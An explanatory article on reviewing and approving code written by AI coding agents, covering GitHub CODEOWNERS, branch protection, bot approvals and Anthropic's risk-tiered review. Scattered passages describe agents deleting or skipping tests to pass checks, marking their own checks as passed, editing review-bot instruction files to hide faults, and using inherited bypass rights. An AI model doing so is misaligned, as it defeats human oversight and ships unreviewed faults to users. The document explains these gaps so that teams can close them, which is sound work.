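# How production code written by AI agents is reviewed and approved

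## How a code change reaches production, and why agents strain its review

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program, usually before the change takes effect. Most large software companies have some form of it, and for decades it meant people reading code that other people had written. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and proposes finished code changes with little step-by-step direction. At some companies, agents now write much of the code that goes into production, the live system that customers use, and they write it faster than the staff can read it.

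### The path of one change

Take an invented case. An online shop's checkout page rejects a discount code whenever a customer pastes it with a space at the end, and someone in customer support files a request for a fix. The shop keeps its code in a repository, a store that holds the project's files and the history of every edit to them. A repository can hold several parallel versions of the code, called branches. One is the default branch, often named "main", and the shop builds its live site from it. The author of the fix may be an engineer or a coding agent working for one. Either way the author starts a new branch, which, as GitHub's *Proposing changes to your work with pull requests* explains, keeps the work from affecting the other branches. (GitHub is the most widely used host for repositories.)

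The author changes two lines so that the page removes spaces from whatever the customer typed. The author also adds a test, a small program that runs the code on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. As a first check, the author runs the tests before showing the work to anyone.

Next the author opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes submitted for review before it joins the main codebase. The pull request shows a diff, the list of lines that the change would remove and add. Meta calls the whole proposal a "diff". Pull requests reveal problems before they reach the main branch, according to GitHub's *About pull requests*, and record what changed and why.

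Opening the pull request starts automated checks. These are part of CI/CD (continuous integration and delivery), the automated building, testing and release of each change. Servers build the program with the change included, run the tests, and run static analysis, which searches code for known kinds of mistake without executing it. A warning doesn't always stop a change. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes how, at Google in the 2010s, some failed checks blocked a change until the developer explicitly overrode them, while findings from a separate system of 110 analysers did not necessarily block it. Many teams now add a review bot at this stage, an automated reviewer, usually built on a language model, that comments on pull requests.

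Then a person reads the diff, comments on particular lines, waits for the author to answer or amend, and approves. Google divides this approval into three parts, according to its book on its engineering practices. Another engineer confirms that the code does what its author claims and that others can understand it. A code owner, a person or team that must approve changes to named files, agrees that the change belongs in that part of the codebase. Someone trained in the conventions of the programming language checks that the code follows them. One reviewer often covers all three, and an author who owns the files and has the language training needs only the first. That approval must come from someone else because of separation of duties, the principle that the person who makes a change may not be the only one to approve it.

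Merging adds the approved change to the main codebase. Branch protection, a set of repository rules, blocks a merge until the change has the required approvals and has passed the required checks. A busy team can also use a merge queue, in which GitHub merges each pull request once its required checks have passed (GitHub, *Incorporating changes from a pull request*).

The merged fix typically goes to staging, a copy of the live system that customers cannot see, where staff or scripts test it. The team then releases it to customers, often to a small percentage of them at first. After release, monitoring software tracks error rates, response times and orders per minute, and alerts the engineer on duty when a figure leaves its normal range.

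Suppose the fix removes every space, even those in the middle, and the shop once printed a batch of vouchers with the code "SPRING 20", which needs its space. The new test passes because its author didn't think of those vouchers, and the old tests pass too. A reviewer who remembers the promotion would stop the change in seconds, but one who doesn't would probably approve it. The fault would then be an escaped defect, one that passes every check and reaches production, and the first sign of it might be a rise in rejected codes on a monitoring chart. The team would revert the change, which means undoing it after the merge. A revert restores the old code but not the lost sales, and it may repair very little if a faulty change has deleted customer records.

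### What review was for

Today's code review grew out of the code inspection, which Fagan formalised in 1976. A group met and went through code line by line, looking for defects. The meetings were slow and hard to schedule, so companies gradually moved to a lighter kind of review, in which one or two colleagues read a change in a web tool when they have time. Finding defects remained the obvious reason for review, but it came to serve other purposes too.

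One of Google's first employees told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced code review mainly to force developers to write code that other developers could understand. Finding bugs was a welcome but secondary benefit. Google also wanted more than one person to know each piece of code, so that the knowledge would remain when someone left. The company's book likewise ranks checking correctness below keeping code comprehensible as the codebase grows.

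Review also keeps someone accountable. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013), managers at Microsoft said that nobody should be able to alter the code "secretly". An approved pull request records who proposed the change and who approved it, so the team knows whom to ask after a failure. Osmani (2026) argues in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* that a person still has to answer for the code, however much of it a model produced.

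### What the early studies found

Three studies from before coding agents looked at how well review did these jobs. They describe people reading code written by other people, but much of the current advice on review still relies on them.

Bacchelli and Bird observed and interviewed 17 Microsoft developers, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. In both surveyed groups, 44% ranked finding defects as their top motive for code review. Yet only 14% of the comments concerned defects, while 29% proposed improvements such as clearer names or the removal of dead code. Of the 78 comments on defects, 65 concerned small logic errors and 5 concerned security. One senior developer recalled reviews where people commented on formatting and missed security problems.

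These figures show what reviewers wrote about. They don't measure the share of faults reviewers caught, because nobody knew how many faults the changes contained, and some discussion took place face to face and left no comment. Even so, Bacchelli and Bird warned teams against relying on review for quality assurance. The Google study provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Of 44 engineers surveyed about a change they had recently put through review, 2 said the comments had identified a bug, though all 44 called review at Google valuable overall.

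The Microsoft interviews suggest that the number was so low because reviewers struggled to understand the changes. Reviewers said the hardest part was working out why the author had made the change, and in the survey 91% of programmers said unfamiliar files took longer to review. Most (82%) also said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which they described as deeper and more likely to catch subtle defects. The "SPRING 20" fault is one of these subtle defects, because nothing in the two changed lines looks wrong and the reviewer has to know something that isn't in the diff.

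Engineers still quote the numbers from the third study. Over ten months ending in May 2006, 50 developers at Cisco, the network equipment maker, reviewed every change to a conferencing product. Smart Bear, a company that sold review software, analysed 2,500 of those reviews. Its own summary, AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, refers readers to the book *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* for the full data. Smart Bear judged how well reviewers were working by defect density, the number of defects they found per thousand lines. Density dropped sharply once a review covered more than 200 lines. Based on the study, Smart Bear advised reviewers to keep each review under 200 lines and never exceed 400, to read no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and to stop after about an hour.

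The evidence for these limits has several weaknesses. Smart Bear's founder, Jason Cohen, acknowledged to Dr. Dobb's that Cisco ran the reviews in Smart Bear's own product, and Smart Bear had an interest in showing that light reviews work. The length of changes was not randomly assigned, so long changes may simply have had fewer faults per line. The totals are also odd, since 3.2 million lines in 2,500 reviews is an average of 1,280 lines per review. Even if every review had contained 400 lines, the total would have been only one million, so more than two-thirds of the code must have been in reviews that exceeded the limit. *Modern Code Review*, an online textbook by Duerschmid that shares its title with the Google paper, cites later work by Mariotto and colleagues (2025) in which 66% to 75% of all detected defects were in pull requests of 200 to 400 lines. This is weaker support for the rule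 than it sounds, because the share depends on how many pull requests were that size.

A tired reviewer with too much code to read almost certainly finds fewer problems. Google's practice fitted this, as its reviewers typically had little code to read. Sadowski and colleagues studied about nine million changes from 2014 to 2016 and found a median of 24 lines and one reviewer per change. The median review took under four hours, compared with roughly 15 to 20 hours in earlier studies of AMD, Microsoft and Google's own Chrome OS project. The median developer wrote about three changes a week and reviewed four, and developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing.

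### The arithmetic of reading

The shop's change went through, in order, the author's own tests, the automated checks, the review bot, the reviewer, the code owner, the branch protection rules, staging, gradual release and monitoring. A team can speed up most of these steps by renting more computers, but the reviewer and the code owner work only as fast as a person can read.

The numbers in this example are invented, except the reading speed, which comes from the Cisco advice. Ten engineers each write 500 lines a day, and a colleague reads each engineer's code at 400 lines an hour. Reading the team's 5,000 lines takes 12.5 hours, about a sixth of its 80 working hours a day. Then the engineers start using agents, and output rises.

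| Output compared with the start | Lines a day | Hours of reading a day | Hours per engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 5,000 | 12.5 | 1.25 |
| Twice | 10,000 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Four times | 20,000 | 50 | 5 |
| Eight times | 40,000 | 100 | 10 |

The AI company Anthropic reports that its code output per engineer has risen about eightfold. With the same increase, the team would need 100 hours a day to read its code, but it has only 80. Even if its engineers did nothing but review, they could keep up with at most 6.4 times their old output. If each engineer can review well for two hours a day, the team can read 8,000 lines a day, which is 1.6 times its old output.

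Hiring doesn't help, because the amount of code to review grows in proportion to the team. At the eightfold rate, each new engineer adds eight hours of possible reading time and 4,000 lines, which take ten hours to read. Smaller pull requests may make each review better, as the Cisco advice says, but reviewers still have to read the same 40,000 lines. Monn makes a similar argument in *What Changes in Code Review When AI Writes the First Draft* and adds that the Cisco limits should apply to agent-written code too, since they describe how people read. He labels this an inference, because nobody has repeated the study on agents' output. He also cites a company where the load per reviewer roughly doubled after it set out to double its output.

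The sum is a rough estimate. It allows too much time for lines that need hardly any reading, such as files that a tool generates or a rename repeated in a hundred places. It allows too little elsewhere, because 400 lines an hour is close to the top of the recommended range and the sum leaves out second readings after the author makes corrections. It also assumes that the author already understands the code. An engineer who typed the discount fix could tell the reviewer why it removes every space, but one whose agent wrote it may have to read it first, so each line then needs two readers. Osmani worries that when such code fails at night, the engineer on duty will find that nobody can explain it.

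A team in this position can do three things, and many do some of each.

A team can read less of the code, usually by sorting changes into risk tiers, which are classes of files or changes that require the same level of checking. People then read the payment code closely and skip the spelling corrections. The sorting has to be right, and a change that looks harmless, such as a two-line fix to a text field, may not be.

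A team can use a bot to review code changes. The bot may only advise, which is the role Osmani would give it, or the team may allow automated approval, in which software approves a change under a written policy and no person reads it. A cautious team first runs the bot in shadow mode, recording its verdicts without acting on them, and compares them with human reviewers' decisions. It may also keep an eval set, a collection of past cases used to test each new version of the bot before use. The bot can take over much of the fault-finding, but it doesn't provide a second person who knows the code, and the team still has to decide who is responsible for the approval.

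Or it can replace reading with tests and judge a change only by how the program behaves. Tests run quickly and don't depend on a reviewer's attention, so this option scales best of the three. But a test covers only the cases that a person or agent thought to include. If the same agent writes the discount fix and its tests, and nothing it has seen mentions the "SPRING 20" vouchers, both will contain the same mistake and every test will pass.

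## Code owners on GitHub: how sign-off on sensitive files is enforced

A team that can't read all its code has to decide which files still need a particular person's approval. On GitHub, it can record this in a plain text file named CODEOWNERS, which lists parts of a repository and the people responsible for them. If branch protection is set up correctly, GitHub blocks a merge until one of those people approves. Otherwise the file has little effect, and the team may not notice.

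### How the file works

According to GitHub's *About code owners*, each line of the file holds a path pattern followed by one or more owners. The pattern can match the whole repository, a folder, a file type or a single file. Owners can be individual accounts or teams, and they need permission to change the repository (write access). When a pull request changes an owned file, GitHub automatically asks the owner for a review, unless the pull request is a draft.

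If several patterns match the same file, GitHub uses only the last one, so general rules belong at the top and exceptions below them. If a line lists several owners, approval from any one of them is enough.

GitHub looks for CODEOWNERS in the `.github` folder, then in the top folder of the repository, then in `docs`, and uses the first copy it finds. It reads the version on the base branch, the branch that the pull request would change. A coding agent therefore can't exempt its own pull request by editing CODEOWNERS in it, because the edit has no effect until someone merges it.

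By default, GitHub only requests reviews from code owners. To make those reviews compulsory, an administrator has to turn on required reviews for the branch and then the option "Require review from Code Owners". Without that option, the CODEOWNERS file "enforces nothing", according to SSW, an Australian software consultancy.

The online shop with the discount codes might use these three lines:

```
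*                      @shop/engineers
/payments/             @shop/payments
/prompts/support.md    @dana
```

The first line makes the engineering team the default owner of everything. The second gives the payments folder to the payments team. The third makes Dana the only owner of a prompt file, which contains the written instructions for the shop's customer support chatbot. Changing one sentence in that file can make the chatbot promise refunds that the shop doesn't give. Anthropic also has named owners for the main instructions of Claude Code, its coding agent.

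| Files that the pull request changes | Who must approve |
|---|---|
| The checkout page | One member of the engineering team |
| A file in the payments folder | One member of the payments team |
| A payments file and the support prompt | One member of the payments team, and Dana |
| A payments file and the checkout page | One member of each team |

In the third row, the engineering team can't give code owner approval for either file, even though its pattern matches both, because a later line also matches each one. If Dana also belonged to the payments team, her approval alone would be enough for both files. If someone moved the first line to the bottom, it would override the other two, and any engineer could approve changes to payments.

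Another weakness of the third line is that no owner can approve Dana's edits to her own prompt. She is the only owner on that line, and the author of a pull request can't approve it, according to a copy of GitHub's documentation hosted by DagsHub. Unless the shop adds a second owner, someone will have to override the rule every time she edits the prompt.

CODEOWNERS also can't require two approvals from the same team. GitHub offers a separate rule for that, which left its trial phase in February 2026. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the example of authentication files that always need two reviews from the security team. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, an administrator can name up to 15 teams and require up to ten approvals from each. The rule works only with teams, so a file with an individual owner still needs CODEOWNERS.

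### Later edits, bypass rights and checks

Suppose Dana approves a new version of the prompt on Monday, and on Tuesday the agent pushes another edit to the same pull request. By default her approval still counts, although she hasn't seen the new text. A team can set GitHub to dismiss stale approvals whenever the diff changes. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, warns in its guidance *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* that an attacker could otherwise wait for the approval and add dangerous code just before the merge.

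GitHub's *About protected branches* describes a milder option as a compromise for pull requests with many reviewers. This option keeps old approvals but requires that someone other than the last person to push has approved the latest version. GitHub considers dismissing old approvals safer if a team worries about people slipping unapproved code into an approved pull request. Dismissal makes more work for the owner when an agent is the author, because the agent may push a new edit after every comment and the owner then has to approve again each time. It makes sense to have the agent deal with the bot's comments and the failed tests before asking the owner to approve.

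By default, branch protection doesn't apply to administrators or to people with a special bypass permission. A team can change this by turning on "Do not allow bypassing the above settings". For teams that want an exception for emergencies, GitHub (2023) suggested giving a designated team the right to bypass the rules. Rulesets, GitHub's newer alternative to branch protection, can let software accounts as well as people bypass the rules. An agent that works through an administrator's account may also have the administrator's exemption, even if no one intended it.

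Required checks, such as the shop's automated tests, apply in addition to the owner's approval. GitHub accepts a required check if its result is "successful", "skipped" or "neutral", so a change that causes a test to be skipped can still pass. Agents sometimes weaken tests to get a change through. @IT's *AIが書いたコード「問題なさそう」こそ本当は危ない GitHubが警告する“地雷”の正体* (2026), a Japanese report on a reviewing guide that GitHub published in May, lists deleted tests, skipped steps and commands that let the build continue after a failure. In the guide, GitHub tells reviewers to ask for an explicit justification for such changes before continuing.

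Unless the team specifies which application must report a check, any person or program with write access can set the check's result, so an agent with that access could mark its own work as passed. Naming the application prevents this. If the test configuration has a code owner, a person also has to approve any change that would loosen it.

### Who is the author when an agent writes?

Who may approve a pull request on GitHub depends partly on which account opened it. This worked well when that account belonged to the person who wrote the code.

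Say Priya, an engineer on the payments team, asks an agent to change how the shop calculates refunds. If the agent runs on her laptop and uses her GitHub account, GitHub treats Priya as the author, so she can't approve the pull request and a colleague on the payments team has to. That is the right outcome, but the pull request may not show that an agent wrote the code. The agent also has Priya's permissions, and since she is a code owner, it could approve other people's changes to payments in her name.

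If the agent has its own bot account, the record is clearer, but the bot is now the author, so Priya may be able to approve the change. Because she belongs to the payments team, her approval would also satisfy the code-owner rule. She would then have both requested and approved the change, and no second person would have reviewed it. Requiring approval from someone other than the last person to push wouldn't prevent this, because the bot pushed the code.

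GitHub has closed this gap for Copilot, its own coding agent. A person who asks Copilot for a pull request can approve it, but that approval doesn't count toward the required number and someone else must approve, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. GitHub states this rule only for Copilot, and it may be unable to tell who instructed another company's bot. A team that uses such a bot can check whether the requester's approval counts by having the bot open a harmless pull request and the requester approve it.

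GitHub Actions, the service that runs automated jobs such as tests, also doesn't run on Copilot's pull requests by default until a person clicks a button, because those jobs may have access to passwords and other secrets. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to remove this step (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). The agent then gets its test results sooner, but its code runs before anyone has looked at it.

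### When the approver is a bot

In 2025 GitHub still described approval as something only people gave. Its *Code review in the age of AI* called the pull request a social contract under which nothing ships "until a person is willing to own it", and said the developer who clicks the merge button is accountable.

On 1 September 2026 GitHub began letting Copilot give approvals that count toward the number required to merge a pull request. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes the feature as a public preview, off by default. Administrators can enable it for a whole organisation or for single repositories, and can limit it to certain file paths. A new push cancels Copilot's approval. With the feature enabled, the person merging a pull request may no longer need a colleague's approval.

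A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own agent. Suppose a repository requires one approval and has Copilot approvals turned on. If Priya asks Copilot for a change, her approval doesn't count, but Copilot's might, since GitHub's announcement makes no exception for code written by Copilot's agent. In that case, Copilot's approval would satisfy a requirement meant to ensure that a second person reviews the change.

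Anthropic warns about this problem in its training material for companies that use Claude. It explains that requiring a certain number of approvals isn't enough for separation of duties, because GitHub can count a bot's approval toward the total. It advises teams to require review from code owners, give every path an owner and make sure all the owners are people. It also advises them to dismiss approvals after new pushes, turn off bypass rights and keep the owners' credentials away from agents. The advice carries some weight because Anthropic sells both a coding agent and a review bot, and would presumably gain if customers trusted bots with more responsibility.

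Requiring a code owner's approval protects sensitive files better than raising the number of required approvals. When a team raises that number from one to two, a bot can still supply one of them. But if the payments folder has only human owners, one of them has to approve the change, no matter how many bots already have. GitHub says Copilot's approval counts toward the required number, but doesn't say it can replace an owner's.

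Some organisations have kept Copilot in an advisory role. The UK's Ministry of Justice tells its developers that it doesn't replace human review or security review, and that every pull request must still go through the existing approval process.

### What the standards ask for

Many companies are required by law or contract to separate duties. The shop takes card payments, so it has to follow PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. Version 4.0.1 requires a company to review its own software for weaknesses before release. If people do the review, they must be "individuals other than the originating code author" who know how to review code and write it securely, and management must approve the result before release. The standard also requires documented approval by authorised parties for every change to live systems, and separate roles for development and production so that only reviewed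 and approved changes go live.

PCI DSS allows automated code review, and it requires a reviewer other than the originating author only when people do the reviewing. Having a bot give the documented approval is harder, because a company would have to persuade its assessor that a bot can be an authorised party. It is also unclear who counts as the author of code written by an agent. If an agent wrote Priya's refund code, she could argue that she isn't its originating author and may review it herself. GitHub's rule for Copilot treats her as the author, which is the safer interpretation for a company that expects an audit.

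NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, is broader. Under AC-5, its control on separation of duties, an organisation identifies and documents the duties that different people must perform, and sets access rights to support the division. The control doesn't mention pull requests or set a number of reviewers. To follow it, the shop would write down that whoever requests a payments change may not be its only approver, then configure GitHub to match. The policy wouldn't help much if every engineer had bypass rights.

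In the German article *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben*, Cornelißen (2026) thinks that GitHub designed the new approval feature better than the headline suggests, but he advises teams to talk to someone outside the development department before they switch it on. Auditors should at least be able to find bot approvals more easily now, since GitHub announced in November that companies can identify Copilot's output through the GitHub API (*Copilot code review*, 2026).

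### How ownership fails

The simplest failure is a file without an owner. If a CODEOWNERS line has a path but no name after it, anyone with write access can approve changes to the files it covers. Teams sometimes omit the name on purpose to exempt a folder, but it also happens by accident. SSW warns about a line that contains only a team's name. GitHub treats the name as a path with no owners, so the line matches nothing and GitHub requests no review. GitHub also skips lines with invalid syntax and assigns no owner if the named account doesn't exist or lacks write access. None of this triggers a warning in the pull request. SSW advises checking GitHub's list of errors after every edit to the file and whenever someone leaves the team.

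While Dana is on holiday, nobody can merge a change to the support prompt, and colleagues may be tempted to ask an administrator to bypass the rule. If she resigns and loses her access, however, GitHub no longer recognises her as the owner, and the prompt loses its protection without anyone deciding that it should.

Code owners are more often overloaded than absent, and agents add to their load. The earlier team of ten, for example, produced 40,000 lines a day with agents. If a fifth of that code is in the payments folder, its owners have 8,000 lines to read each day. At 400 lines an hour, that takes 20 hours, or ten hours each for two owners. More owners could share the work, since one approval is enough, but the shop assigned few owners to the folder because few people understand payments.

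An overloaded owner can still click "approve". GitHub records the approval but can't detect whether the owner read the file, and agents' work makes the reading easy to skip. As @IT reports from GitHub's guide, agents' pull requests are risky precisely because they look tidy and pass their tests. The agent lacks information about the system's past failures and about constraints that nobody wrote down in the repository. The owner may know about them, but has to read the change to use that knowledge.

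Even if every owner reads carefully, a change can affect sensitive behaviour without the right team reviewing it, because CODEOWNERS protects file paths and the behaviour may depend on files that team doesn't own. For example, the shop's payments folder might hold the code that checks refunds against a limit, while the limit is set in a general settings file owned by all the engineers. An agent told to reduce complaints about rejected refunds could raise the limit from £50 to £5,000. Any engineer could approve that change, and the payments team wouldn't get a review request. Dana has the same problem if another file determines which AI model the chatbot uses or which documents it can read.

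Copilot reads its review instructions from the branch under review so that developers can test changes to them, according to GitHub. The instructions can be in any of several files, including `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md` and `REVIEW.md`. An agent could therefore add a sentence telling Copilot to ignore a certain kind of fault, and that sentence would apply to the review of the same pull request. GitHub reads CODEOWNERS, by contrast, from the base branch. If Copilot's approvals count, the instruction files need human owners as much as the payments code does. Anthropic's review service also takes its policy from `REVIEW.md`, which sets out what the bot looks for and skips. Its findings don't approve or block anything, but a careless edit to that file could still hide faults from the owner who does approve.

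The last file to protect is CODEOWNERS itself. In the shop's example it falls under the first line, so any engineer can approve a change to it. A pull request titled "tidy up old settings" could delete the payments line, and after the merge a second pull request could change the payments code with any engineer's approval. GitHub recommends keeping the file in the `.github` folder and giving either the file or the whole folder an owner. GitHub looks in that folder first, so if the shop kept the file in its top folder and protected only that copy, someone could add a new one in `.github` that GitHub would use instead. Giving the whole folder an owner also protects the files that define the automated jobs.

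### Should owners need a second person?

Most of these measures give code owners more to read, but Artie Shevchenko, who spoke at the Craft software conference, proposes giving them less. According to InfoQ's *Rigorous Yet Sustainable Human Reviews in the AI Era*, he suggests that owners who change their own code should rely on AI review alone. The owner would notify the other owners, the AI would approve the change and the owner would merge it. People would still review changes from anyone who isn't an owner.

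His main reason is that reviewers get tired. He argues that careful review was always hard, and that everyone has a limit beyond which each further review is much more tiring. A colleague's review adds the least when an owner changes code they already know. The policy would also encourage engineers to learn a part of the system well enough to become its owner, because owners would not have to wait for reviews.

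Shevchenko himself concludes that the policy works only in small teams. If only a few engineers are owners, he argues, they will still spend most of their time on other people's changes, and the policy will save very little. Most of the team would have to be owners, but a company can't hand out ownership freely without damaging the design of its software. For complicated changes, he also wants the owner to write a rough version first, let the AI suggest improvements and then review each suggestion individually, so that they understand the solution before the AI works on it.

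That last habit matters a great deal to the proposal. If an owner gives an agent a one-sentence prompt and merges the result, nobody has read the code. GitHub can't distinguish that owner from one who has read the code by writing a rough version and checking every suggestion.

An AI reviewer can also miss serious faults. GitHub tested review by AI models on 219 proposed changes from open-source projects, with a budget of $3 per review. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports that the best set-up with a single model caught 61.3% of the critical bugs, and two models from different companies together caught 66.2%. Because even the pair missed about a third of these bugs, an AI approval is weak evidence that a change has no serious fault. Without a score for human reviewers on the same changes, we can't tell whether a colleague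 would have done better.

A colleague may also know things that aren't in the repository, such as the "SPRING 20" vouchers. Shevchenko's notice to the other owners might reach someone who remembers them, but a notice is easy to ignore and doesn't delay the merge. He also worries about teams losing their shared understanding, which he calls cognitive debt, yet his policy removes one way colleagues learn each other's code.

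GitHub's settings don't fit the policy well either. With the code-owner requirement on, an owner's pull request still needs approval from another owner. A team could drop the requirement and count Copilot's approval instead, but non-owners could then rely on that approval too, because GitHub lets administrators limit it by file path but not by author. Giving owners bypass rights would solve that problem but would also let them skip the AI review. The team would probably have to build its own check that compares the pull request's author with the list of owners.

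The time saved may well be worth the risk for a team of four that maintains an internal dashboard, since a fault would do little harm and the team could quickly revert the change. The shop's payments folder is a poor candidate because a wrong refund may be hard to recover, and the shop would have to explain to its PCI assessor why the person who made the change was the only one who approved it.

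## Anthropic: people approve the core, a bot reviews the rest

The Anthropic team that builds Claude Code has gone further than Shevchenko proposes. For some changes, a bot's review is the only one, even if the author doesn't own the files. Cat Wu, who leads product for Claude Code, and her colleague Thariq Shihipar described the practice on stage in July 2026. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, asked them whether a person reviews every line that goes into the product, and they said it depends on the part.

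### Who approves what

Important areas of the code have code owners, and an owner must approve any pull request that touches them. Shihipar's example was the system prompt, Claude Code's main instructions. Wu said the team runs large sets of tests on the prompt but still doesn't have complete confidence in each change. Some faults are in how Claude Code behaves with users, who dislike being told to go to sleep or having it stop after two of five tasks to ask whether it should continue.

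The review bot comments on every pull request and often does most of the review. An owner also reads the most critical changes, which are those to the core of Claude Code and of other products. The bot alone reviews changes to what Wu called the "outer layers". The team adds a test whenever something fails, and it has built an environment in which Claude can operate Claude Code and check that it works.

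By October the team was using three risk tiers. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) is the team's own account, and @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of it, lists what each tier requires. The feature flags in the first row are switches that turn new code on or off without a new release.

| Risk tier | Examples | People who must approve |
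|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a feature flag | None, if the automated reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching, the automatic updater and the system prompt | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A classifier, a program that reads each change and sorts it, chooses the tier. Another classifier then decides whether a person should look at a change whose tier doesn't require it. This can catch problems that a CODEOWNERS file can't, such as the raised refund limit in the shop's general settings file, because a classifier that reads the edit may detect that it concerns refunds. It can also get this wrong, whereas a rule about a folder applies every time. The Claude Code team uses both classifiers and path rules, and changes to some paths always need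 a person.

Open findings from the bot, or from a separate automated security review, block the merge until someone fixes the problem or closes the discussion with a reason. An agent often makes the fix. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) reports that on the Claude Code team, an agent commonly handles failed checks and review comments while the author does something else. In the lowest tier, an agent can write a change, a bot can review it, an agent can repair it, and the change can merge before anyone but its author has read it, and even the author may not have read it closely.

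The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, and Wang says that person can be the author. If an agent wrote the code, the author is presumably the engineer who asked for it. GitHub, by contrast, doesn't count that engineer's approval on Copilot's pull requests. Anthropic's advice to customers in *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* is more cautious than the team's own practice and still requires a code owner's approval. In November, Anthropic launched Claude Ship, which lets customers move closer to that practice because it can approve changes under a policy the customer writes.

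Many of the team's changes now start in a chat. Claude Tag is a version of Claude that works in Slack, the workplace messaging service. Anyone in a channel can ask it for a change, and a team can tell it to watch for bug reports and open a pull request for each. Wu said that Anthropic's internal version lands 65% of her product engineering team's pull requests. She told Willison that the figure was for that team only, not the whole company. The figure doesn't show how many of those pull requests a person approved.

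### How the team withdrew human review

Wu said it took more than six months to reach the point where the bot reviews some changes alone. At first, people reviewed everything and the bot's comments were extra. Anthropic released the bot to customers in March 2026. Its announcement, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, said that the bot "won't approve PRs" and that approval was still a human decision.

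Human review was already light by then. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, reported on a talk Wu gave at its AI Codecon conference in 2026. For most pull requests, she said, the human reviewer skimmed the code for obvious problems and breaches of design principles, and assumed that the bot had checked whether it worked. The author was responsible for the change from start to finish, including any bugs that appeared after release. Otherwise, Wu said, junior engineers would open large numbers of pull requests and overwhelm senior colleagues with code that might not have been tested enough. Because so much depended on the bot, the team chose the most thorough and expensive version.

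The team then compared the problems the bot caught with the known problems, file by file. Wu didn't say how long each comparison ran or how many problems it covered, but the shop could do something similar with the code for its help pages. For three months, a person and the bot would both review every change. If reviewers, tests and customers found six faults in that time, the shop could stop requiring a person to review those files only if the bot had flagged all six.

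Files where the bot had caught every issue no longer needed a human reviewer. The team gradually added more files to this group, and owners kept reading changes to the core.

Faults still reach users, and the team uses them to improve the bot. After an incident, the team finds the pull requests that caused the problem and works out how to make the bot catch them. It then adds them to an eval set and runs each new version of the bot on the set to check that it still catches the old faults. By October the team was also asking which layer of checking should have stopped the fault, according to @IT. The right fix may be a new test or a stricter rule about who approves, rather than a change to the bot.

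The eval set also helps when the model changes. Willison pointed out that experience with one model may not carry over to the next. He knew which tasks he could trust Opus 4.8 with, but had no quick way to learn the same about its successor, Fable. Wu answered that before switching, the team runs the whole eval set on the new model and checks that it is strictly better than the old one. The team has its own evals, and Anthropic has others for the review bot, which runs on every repository in the company.

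Anthropic recommends that customers build a smaller version of this, starting with 20 to 50 real tasks from recent work, each with a definition of an acceptable result. After an incident, the team responsible for it adds a permanent case to the set. Unlike the Claude Code team's set, these evals test the coding agent's work as well as its reviews.

### What a perfect record leaves out

Wu's stated reason for removing people from the review of a file was that the bot was "catching 100% of the issues there". That figure can only cover issues someone noticed, whether through a reviewer's comment, a failed test or a user's complaint. A fault that everyone misses doesn't lower it. *Claude Fable, Claude Tag, and Anthropic's Culture* (Wu, Shihipar and Willison, 2026), a written version of the talk, similarly describes the result as a local basis for trust, not as a claim that the bot detects every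 possible defect.

The human reviewers may also have set a low standard. If they skimmed the code and assumed it worked, they were unlikely to find a subtle error the bot had missed. The comparison would also not reveal faults like the "SPRING 20" one, which both the bot and a new colleague would miss.

A bot can also have a perfect record on a file by luck if the file has had few known faults. Suppose the bot misses one fault in five, and a file had five known faults during the comparison. The chance that the bot caught all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If a company compared 200 such files, the bot would have a perfect record on around 66 of them. People would stop reading those files, and the bot would still miss one fault in five there. With 20 known faults per file, the chance of a perfect record falls to about 1%, but a file at the edge of a product may take years to collect that many.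 Grouping similar files would help, and Wu may have done this, since she spoke of "changes that touch these files" rather than single files.

Once people stop reviewing the code, the company can no longer use their comments to see what the bot missed, so it has to learn about faults from users, monitoring and incidents. That is acceptable for a misaligned button, which someone will report. It is much less acceptable for a fault that slowly corrupts saved data or gives one customer access to another's files, because the damage may be large before anyone notices.

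The eval set can't fill this gap, because it contains only faults that caused an incident and that someone traced to a pull request. It protects well against repeating a mistake. But the team has already adjusted the bot to catch these faults, so a high score is weak evidence that it will catch new ones. A bot that objected to every change would also catch every fault in the set, so the team needs to include harmless changes in its tests too.

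Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, estimates that the company's current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. He gives the figure in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, published in August 2026. It doesn't contradict Wu's 100%, which was for selected files in another product. These bugs were also harder to catch than most, because they had already passed every check in place at the time, including any human review. Still, the estimate shows that a bot can be a real improvement and miss most of the bugs that cause incidents.

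### Controls across the company

Clinton's article covers all of Anthropic and deals mainly with security. He worries about an agent that an attacker has taken over or misled with hidden instructions, an agent trusting outside software that has been tampered with, and a larger number of ordinary security flaws. A file-by-file record of accidental mistakes is weak evidence about the first two risks.

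Anthropic sorts its code by risk and decides how much to automate for each part. People must approve every change to some codebases, and the company reserves human review for code that is regulated or truly critical. It had already tried this approach on security reviews of project plans. Claude first helped the security team assess the plans. Once the team trusted Claude's judgements, it let other teams approve their own projects when Claude rated the risk as low enough.

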